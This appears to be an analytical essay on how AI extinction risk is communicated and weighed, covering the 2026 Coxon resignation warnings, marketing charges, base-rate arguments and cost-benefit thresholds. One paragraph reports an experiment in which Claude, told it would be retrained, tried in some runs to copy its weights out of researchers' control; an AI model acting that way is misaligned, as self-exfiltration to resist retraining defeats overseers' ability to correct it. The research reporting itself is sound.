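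Critics have often quoted Schneider's passage without its last sentence, which makes it sound like advice to lie. He was describing a conflict, and he did not suggest inflating a probability. But leaving out doubts can still mislead. If a scientist says that an ice sheet could collapse and omits that she thinks the chance is 3%, her listeners will guess the chance themselves, and they may guess high because the outcome is frightening.

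The cost-loss rule removes part of the conflict, because a campaigner who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can argue for caution by pointing to how bad it would be. The post *The basic argument for AI safety* does this, claiming only that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years. A reader objected that the starting estimate for any one decade should be far below 1% and that there was little evidence to raise it. Because the post gave a modest number and a reason for it, the author and the reader could argue about the evidence.

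Small probabilities may not move audiences, however. One campaigner complained in an online debate that many people will accept a 10% chance of extinction, so he tells them his own estimate, about 90%. If he believes it, he is not exaggerating. But the public can get an inflated idea of what a group thinks even when every member is honest. Suppose nine members put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 90%. Their average is 13.5%, but if journalists interview only the last member, the public hears 90%.

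Schneider assumed that admitting doubt loses support. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they gave people figures with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. The figures were about topics such as unemployment, so the result may not apply to forecasts of catastrophe.

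Climate scientists do not seem to have overstated danger to win caution very often. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations. Scientists had underestimated several effects of warming, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and had overestimated less often. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it comes from professional norms of restraint and scepticism. The climate record can't show which way AI researchers err, because they may have different norms and many of them work for companies that sell the technology.

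### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake, and said private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon also wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

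Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of over 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who wrote that more senior staff are generally more concerned. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said he now saw a danger in the very near term. The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure.

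| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | by the end of the decade | none given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade | over 10% |
| Marks | extinction or something similarly bad | possibly the next few years | none given |
| Christiano | irreversible loss of control, in which most people could die | the very near term | "meaningful risk" |
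| Hinton | AI kills all humans | within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

Only Hubinger volunteered a number. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, but he also made his own prediction. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that the world was heading towards some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which AI could already be out of control by the end of 2027. Because he said "could", his prediction could still have been right even if AI is under control then.

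In the exchange quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton argued for caution before he accepted a figure of 10%. He said that people have never made beings that may soon be smarter than they are, so "we should obviously be cautious", and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* His argument for caution would still hold if 10% turned out to be too high, as long as the chance was not negligible.

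No private record has come out in which one of these people gives a lower figure than they gave in public. Axios reports that leading researchers had routinely debated odds of 10%, 20% or more before millions of people found out, and numbers exchanged between colleagues are unlikely to have been invented to scare the public. Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low, which would be odd to volunteer if he wanted to cause as much alarm as possible. Still, people can exaggerate to impress colleagues. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines researchers introducing themselves by their figures, with a few choosing 27% "just to be cheeky". The passage is satire, but a figure given to show that someone belongs to a group may not be a careful statement of belief.

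### What the critics dispute

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, first responded that Coxon "is exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". He meant that Coxon's picture was more alarming than the evidence supports, and did not accuse Coxon of saying more than he believed. Two days after the resignation, in a fuller reply titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that there was good reason to think at least some people at the companies hold these beliefs. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career.

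Marcus thinks the people who warn of human extinction are wrong about the world outside their field. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, neither of which he thinks is true today, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone in that camp do so with sophistication. Researchers can know how to train a model without knowing how wars go. This is an argument for a lower probability, and it does not depend on whether the people he criticizes are sincere. Better evidence about takeover scenarios could settle some of it.

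The British magazine Prospect objects to the framing more than the numbers. It accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men making technology that nobody else can understand, which the industry now seems to believe. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, on the danger of building regulation around "a future fantasy" and neglecting the technology that already exists. In the cost-loss rule, this objection concerns C, which is higher than it seems if attention to extinction distracts lawmakers from job losses and disinformation. How much higher depends on the measure, since outside testing of AI models could help with both extinction risk and present harms.

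The journalist Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do, but Coxon did discuss possible measures. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as optimistic about agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and as saying that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A ban would be a much greater sacrifice than a pacing agreement, so the danger would have to be greater to justify it. Someone who thinks the danger is real but small could therefore support the agreement and oppose the ban.

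Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to paddo, and published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that the essay proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Letting in evaluators would be less burdensome than either of the measures Coxon mentioned, so it could be worth doing at a lower probability of catastrophe.

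The wording of the warnings changed as people repeated them. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, but Marcus's headline denied that it "is going to". Prospect reports that Hinton endorsed Hubinger's "greater than 10 per cent", although he accepted a figure of 10%. These changes are small, but the next person to check whether the warnings came true will probably check the altered versions.

### Are the warnings marketing?

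Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Marcus says that whenever people in the doom camp scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more".

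Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. Companies worth a trillion dollars need to sell something extraordinary, he says, and a technology that could end civilization sounds extremely powerful, and therefore able to handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. He adds that the risks may still be real, so his argument does not imply that the warnings overstate the danger.

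The commercial harm is easier to identify. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. The newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The warnings also send customers an awkward message. Hubinger, for example, said publicly that his employer had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

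Nobody has measured how much warnings raise a company's value to investors or how much they raise the chance of a pause, and either effect could easily be the larger. Suppose a company is worth 100, warnings make investors value it 5% more, and a pause would halve its value. The warnings then gain the company 5. If they also raise the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, that gain is cancelled, and a larger rise leaves the company worse off. By 20 November Anthropic had public investors, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that they can't claim Amodei didn't warn them. The share sale shows that the warnings did not frighten investors off, but not that they attracted any, since investors had other reasons to buy. A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose its risks, so its warnings need not be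 meant to attract investors.

A company gains most clearly from fear when people fear a rival's product. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company supplied direct current, campaigned against George Westinghouse's alternating current, and his allies electrocuted animals in public to show how deadly it was. AI companies warn about their own technology, but they also say that less responsible competitors would build it if they stopped. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the campaigner Jones (2026) suspects them of wanting regulation that would burden smaller rivals. That motive would explain a company's call for costly licences better than it would explain why an employee resigns and asks for a ban that would also bind his old employer.

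Coxon has interests of his own. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. The companies' interest in selling shares doesn't invalidate their warnings either. An incentive to say something is a reason to look for records of what someone said in private, but it can't replace those records.

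### The search for failed predictions

People accused AI safety campaigners of crying wolf long before Coxon resigned. At a New York Times conference, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. A writer who shares the campaigners' worries then looked for failed predictions. None of the five published accusations the writer collected cited one, and a request on Twitter produced no specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably already agreed with the writer, so the search could have missed some.

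Critics mostly proposed precautions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a halt in TIME magazine. None of the three appears to have given a date for disaster or claimed that existing models put people in immediate danger. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and supports a pause still expects that there will probably be no disaster, with or without the pause. Counting the quiet years that follow as her failed prediction confuses how likely a disaster must be for her to support a pause with how likely she thinks it is.

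In 2023, Hinton forecast that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Because nobody can call that forecast false before 2043, it can't earn him much credit until then. Yudkowsky often refuses to give dates. He may be right that nobody can know them, but critics have reason to distrust warnings of a disaster that can be postponed forever.

The writer conceded that some campaigners had overreached. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, including the withdrawal of any that developers could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that level. The threshold now looks unworkably low, but a rule can be too cautious even if nobody misstated a probability.

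A popular account called AI Safety Memes is a clearer case of overstatement than any of the open letters. In an experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they would retrain it to behave badly, and in some runs it tried to copy itself out of their control. The account presented this as Anthropic catching Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. It left out that the researchers had set up the situation. One of them complained that readers would think the attempt had happened outside a test. A defender replied that the post stayed close to the researcher's own summary and that every summary drops some context. But the context missing here would have changed most readers' estimate of the danger.

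The writer also said that if AI able to take control from humanity has not appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the campaigners cried wolf. That would be fair to campaigners who gave such AI a 95% chance of arriving within the decade, but much less fair to those who gave it 30%.

### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

Critics most often cite the case of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published a much smaller version and kept back the full model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news articles, impersonation, spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported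 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

When OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, it warned about spam and disinformation and said nothing about extinction. People remember the episode as the time OpenAI said a feeble chatbot was too dangerous to release, which is almost how headlines put it within a day, and some now list it among failed prophecies of doom. Many researchers at the time accused the company of seeking publicity, and it did get publicity. To show that it exaggerated strategically, they would need evidence that its staff privately thought misuse was less likely than they said.

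The outcome of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is weaker evidence for either side than it seems. When OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, it had released only the smaller versions, so the report could not show that releasing the full model in February 2019 would have been harmless. Whether the nine-month delay was sensible depends on how likely misuse was, how much harm it would have done and what researchers lost by waiting. OpenAI published no figures for these, so others could easily supply their own afterwards.

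### What exaggeration costs

If listeners learn that some experts inflate their estimates, they have reason to discount the honest estimates too. Suppose half the researchers who say "10%" believe it, and the other half believe 1% and have multiplied by ten. A listener who knows this but can't tell them apart should treat "10%" as 5.5%. If her threshold for supporting a precaution is 8%, she won't support it, though she would have if she could trust the 10%. To convey a 10% risk, an honest researcher would have to say about 18%. He would then be exaggerating too, and listeners would have reason to discount everyone further.

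Jones claims that the public is already tired of hyperbole and increasingly doesn't know what to believe, but he gives no data. Judging by the weather studies, false alarms probably cause some loss of trust, but those studies concern warnings that people hear many times a year. In 2023 some people who were worried about AI risk feared that the publicity had come too soon, and that politicians who had taken the risk seriously would look silly by 2028. Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly enough to prevent this. Coxon's posts are a rough test of the fear, because they came three and a half years after the pause letter, with no catastrophe in between, and reached far more people than Leike's had. But the people they reached did not necessarily trust them, and no survey is at hand that tracks how much people believe such warnings over time.

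Exaggeration also leads people who believe it to make worse decisions. A government that is told the risk is 20% when its advisers believe it is 2% may ban a useful technology, or spend money on reducing AI risk that would have saved more lives if spent on pandemics. The exaggerator appears to supply only a forecast but has replaced the government's judgment of the tradeoffs with her own.

### Playing the danger down

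The same test applies to people who gain from playing down the danger. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but says 1% to avoid regulation misleads the public just as much, and the proof would again be a private estimate for the same event. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found evidence of this kind about the oil company Exxon in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They compared forecasts that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was.

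No comparable record has come out about an AI company, but Coxon alleged something similar. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe, which is the opposite of what the marketing charge implies. This is one former employee's account, and he named nobody. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned is loosely consistent with it.

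Anthropic's reports sound calmer than its staff. In August 2026 the company rated as low the risk that its models would go wrong in ways that would let them exploit a powerful organization's systems, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. A month later Hubinger said there was over a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. The two statements are consistent, because the company was judging current models and Hubinger was judging superintelligence that might come within ten years. He had also called the risk from present models low. A critic would need higher internal estimates for the same models to show that the August assessment understated the danger.

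Investors deserve the same scrutiny. Sarah Guo, who founded a venture capital firm, has said that she isn't worried about extinction, because people have had the same fear about every new technology from trains to electricity. She stands to gain if the public agrees with her. But this doesn't prove that she is hiding a higher estimate, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't prove that Hubinger is hiding a lower one. Her argument from history has to be judged on its merits.

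## Does a low base rate justify dismissing a risk?

Sarah Guo's remark about trains and electricity is one version of a common argument that AI will probably not kill everyone because past predictions of doom failed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The argument is a reason to assign a lower probability to an AI catastrophe. Whether it is also a reason to do nothing depends on how probable a catastrophe must be to justify action, which the argument leaves out.

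### The record of failed predictions

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller lists failed predictions, mostly about war. After the First World War, Britain's prime minister said the next one would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. The Cold War ended without one, and Mueller thinks people then became alarmed about Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI. He adds that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim they were "90 percent right".

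A single decade without a catastrophe can't refute a 10% forecast, but a long series of such forecasts is easier to test. If fifty people had each given a different catastrophe a 10% chance and none had happened, the odds of that would be about 1 in 200 if their forecasts were well calibrated. But Mueller's examples are mostly confident predictions like Morgenthau's, so they are stronger evidence against being sure of catastrophe than against thinking it possible.

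The strongest form of the argument is that frequent false alarms make expert warnings weaker evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) claims that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply, and that similar ideas of doom spread through society in similar ways. Suppose someone thinks that 1% of major new technologies could cause a global catastrophe. If experts warn about all of the dangerous technologies and only 5% of the harmless ones, a warning should raise her credence from 1% to about 17%. If they also warn about 80% of the harmless ones, her credence should rise only to about 1.2%. So a history of false alarms should lower the credence of anyone who is worried mainly because experts are. It matters less to someone who has studied the AI systems herself, and the article acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate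 separately.

Guo's examples don't belong in that history. Palladium looked for popular fears of a technological apocalypse when trains and electric light arrived and found none. The closest was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, but they weren't predicting human extinction. Trains are evidence about how often new technologies cause global catastrophes, not about how often people wrongly predict them.

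Some of the predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Mueller himself agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented nuclear war, the fact that none happened doesn't show that the fear was foolish. Similarly, programmers spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had never been a serious problem. A base rate measured while people were taking precautions can be much lower than the rate without them.

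### What fifty harmless technologies can rule out

Suppose 50 major technologies have come into use without causing a global catastrophe, and each had the same chance r of causing one. The chance that none of them would cause one is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when r is about 5.8%. At any higher rate, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say the record rules out higher rates with 95% confidence.

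A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 3/50, or 6%. It works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and it is accurate once there are a few dozen cases. The table gives the exact figures.

| Cases without a catastrophe | Highest rate the record allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
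| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 5.8% is an upper limit, not an estimate, since a true rate of zero would also produce 50 harmless technologies. But showing from the record alone that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 comparable cases.

Deciding which past technologies are comparable to AI is harder than counting them. Adding bicycles and zips to the list would lower the upper limit on the risk, but we would learn nothing about AI. If only five past technologies had a credible way of killing most of humanity, the limit is 45%, which is too high to be very informative.

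The space shuttle Challenger illustrates both problems. Before its last launch in 1986, all 24 shuttle flights had returned safely, a record consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. The 24 flights were therefore poor evidence about this one. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the case with AI and points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have only rough and contested expert judgments, and they have to use them because doing nothing is also a choice.

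A short record doesn't require a high credence in catastrophe, however. Even without a record of 3,000 harmless railways, we could be confident that trains won't end the world, because there is no plausible way they could. The wartime physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had no record of atomic explosions, but they calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this as a model for the AI debate. But nobody has produced a comparable calculation showing that advanced AI is safe or unsafe.

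### From "unlikely" to "ignore"

Suppose the history of false alarms persuades someone to cut her credence in an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1%. Under the cost-loss rule, she should drop any precaution whose threshold lies between those figures, such as one that is worthwhile only above 5%, but she should still want one with a threshold of 0.1%.

Even a sceptical forecast may be high enough to justify some precautions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than people who give much higher figures. Someone who agrees with her has a reason to reject precautions that cost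 more than 1/260 of the loss they would prevent, but would need another reason to reject those that cost less.

To reject even the least burdensome precautions, a sceptic needs a very low credence in the risk, far lower than the record of a few dozen past technologies can support. Justifying that credence takes a further argument, which might be wrong.

### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

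Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The overall chance of catastrophe is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound, plus the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the result depends almost entirely on how likely catastrophe would be if it is flawed.

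| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues use 0.1%, which makes the catastrophe a thousand times more likely than the report claimed. Using 1% makes it ten thousand times more likely.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists' model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

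The paper's main example is the risk from particle colliders, which some people feared could create a black hole or a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. One study put the risk from such matter at a collider in New York State below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

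Safety reports had also relied on the fact that cosmic rays have hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that anyone able to look at this record would be living on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for this and found the risk was still tiny, but the collider had by then run for five years with a flawed argument for its safety. The same problem affects any estimate of the risk of human extinction from past technologies. If one of them had caused extinction, nobody would be here to study the record, so that part of the clean record is guaranteed. People would survive smaller catastrophes and could report them, so the absence of those is better evidence of safety.

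Physicists gave three successive arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. The black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have eaten dense stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in one argument would not undermine the others. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the whole case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for so low a figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that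 Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the safety case, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small mostly reflects his confidence in the theory. The collider has since run for years without harm, as people on both sides of this dispute expected.

A critic might object that a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. That is a fair objection when the estimate is moderate, but when it is one in a billion, almost any other number is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty, so someone whose argument makes doom 99% likely should also allow for a flaw in it. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any mechanism by which the pencil could cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping it is equally likely to end the world,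 so the two risks cancel.

The same formula applies to the argument from past failures. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that AI is like earlier technologies, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% if it is and 5% if it isn't. Her overall credence in catastrophe should be about 0.26%, nearly all of it from the possibility that AI is different. More examples of harmless technologies would hardly change this estimate, but evidence about whether AI resembles them would.

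### L'Aquila

Repeated tremors shook L'Aquila for three months before the 2009 earthquake. The chance of a damaging earthquake on any given day had risen sharply but was still very low. Forecasting models often put the daily chance below 1% even during such a sequence. Short-term models can give probabilities more than a hundred times the usual level, according to Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*.

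Italy's civil protection department convened its risk commission to respond to unfounded predictions that were frightening residents. Azarbakht and Douglas add that the commission lacked the means to assess and report the changing hazard accurately. In a television interview at the time, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. The odds of a large earthquake had in fact gone up. Prosecutors later argued that some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. The appeal judges who cleared the six scientists upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence from six years to two.

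It doesn't follow that the authorities should have evacuated the city. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined earthquake forecasts with estimates of damage and the cost of evacuation. They found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

A hypothetical example shows why the building matters so much. Suppose a night away from home costs €100 and people value a life at €5 million. The usual chance of a severe earthquake is 1 in 100,000 a night, but tremors have raised it to 1 in 1,000.

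| Resident | Chance of dying if the earthquake comes | Value of leaving on a usual night | Value of leaving during the tremors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a weak stone house | 5% | €2.50 | €250 |
| In a sturdy building | 0.1% | €0.05 | €5 |

During the tremors, the person in the stone house should leave and the person in the sturdy building should stay. If one resident in twenty lives in a weak house, leaving is worth about €17 to the average resident, which is less than it costs, so evacuating everyone would be a mistake. Someone who looked only at the 99.9% chance of a quiet night would tell both residents to stay, and someone who looked only at the hundredfold increase in risk might tell both to go.

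The same kind of analysis can favour evacuation. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016), in *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, applied it to an imagined magnitude 6.6 earthquake in the Swiss city of Basel. They found that evacuating the city centre would be justified if a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or larger came first.

### When dismissal is right

People have to ignore most conceivable disasters, and they are right to ignore one when they think it is too unlikely to justify any available precaution. Judging a disaster to be that unlikely requires a better reason than "it has never happened", such as the lack of any mechanism in the pencil case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that a big enough imagined catastrophe could justify any precaution, however tiny its probability, and replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI catastrophe are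 far from tiny.

Rejecting a precaution can be right even when the danger is real. The precaution may cost too much, like evacuating all of L'Aquila, or do too little. If it would not reduce the danger at all, it isn't justified however likely the danger is. The Irish Times asked whether it makes sense to pay into a pension if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, but cancelling a pension would do nothing to prevent extinction.

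Each precaution should be judged separately, because one that isn't worth taking against extinction may be worth taking against a more likely harm. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* cites the poor record of technology panics, tells readers to keep saving for retirement, and dismisses the idea that AI is about to wipe out humanity. It still supports regulation, because people are already using AI for surveillance and hacking, and some have tried to use it to make biological weapons.

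## How likely must an AI catastrophe be before costly caution pays?

The simplest form of the cost-loss rule assumes that a precaution removes all of the danger. Safety tests, licences and pauses might make an AI catastrophe less likely, but none would make it impossible. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a precaution therefore depends on how well the precaution works, a factor that people who argue about p(doom) often leave out.

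### Precautions that work only in part

Let e be the share of the risk that a precaution removes. Someone who takes it pays C and still faces the disaster with probability p(1 − e), so her expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. If she does nothing, her expected loss is pL. The precaution is the better choice when

p × e × L > C, or p > C/(eL).

A precaution that costs 1 and removes all risk of a disaster that would cost 100 breaks even when the disaster's probability is 1%. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 10%. If it removes a hundredth, it breaks even only when the disaster is certain.

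Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks a safety programme would hardly work can therefore reasonably oppose it, even if someone who puts the chance at 2% supports it. A precaution can also make the danger worse, in which case e is negative and no probability of catastrophe justifies it. Some people argue that a pause in one country would increase the danger, because it might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

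### Putting a price on the risk

US agencies compare risks of death with money using the value of a statistical life, which is generally $10 million according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum.

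At this value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, and cutting that risk by a tenth is worth $10,000. US output per person is about $86,000 a year, so $10,000 equals a little over 1% of that output each year for ten years.

Conversely, the table shows how likely AI must be to kill everyone within ten years for a precaution to be worth its cost, if Americans bear that cost for the whole decade.

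| Cost each year | Removes half of the risk | Removes a tenth | Removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1% of output | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10% of output | 2% | 9% | 86% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.38% in the next decade alone should support spending 1% of output if it removed at least a quarter of the risk. Someone who thought the chance was 10% should support it if it removed a hundredth of the risk.

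These thresholds are based only on the lives of Americans alive today, so they are too high for anyone who also cares about foreigners or future generations. The threshold in the bottom row is probably too low in another respect, because giving up a tenth of one's income hurts more than ten times as much as giving up a hundredth.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) models people who divide their income over a decade between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. They care only about their own lives. At the end of the decade, AI either kills everyone or doesn't.

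In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP halves the removable part, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP halves it again, which lowers the total to 0.625%. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

He then changes one assumption at a time. If the risk is 0.5%, the best spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. It is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Better tools for reducing risk can also lower the best spending. It is 12.5% if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, because people get most of the benefit with less spending.

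Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

However, the main result conflicts with the simple rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $135,000 a person. It lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be an error in the March 2025 draft. The model includes ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect in the model's equation as dividing the risk by ten.

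| Risk over the decade | Best yearly spending in the draft | With ten years of costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | nothing |
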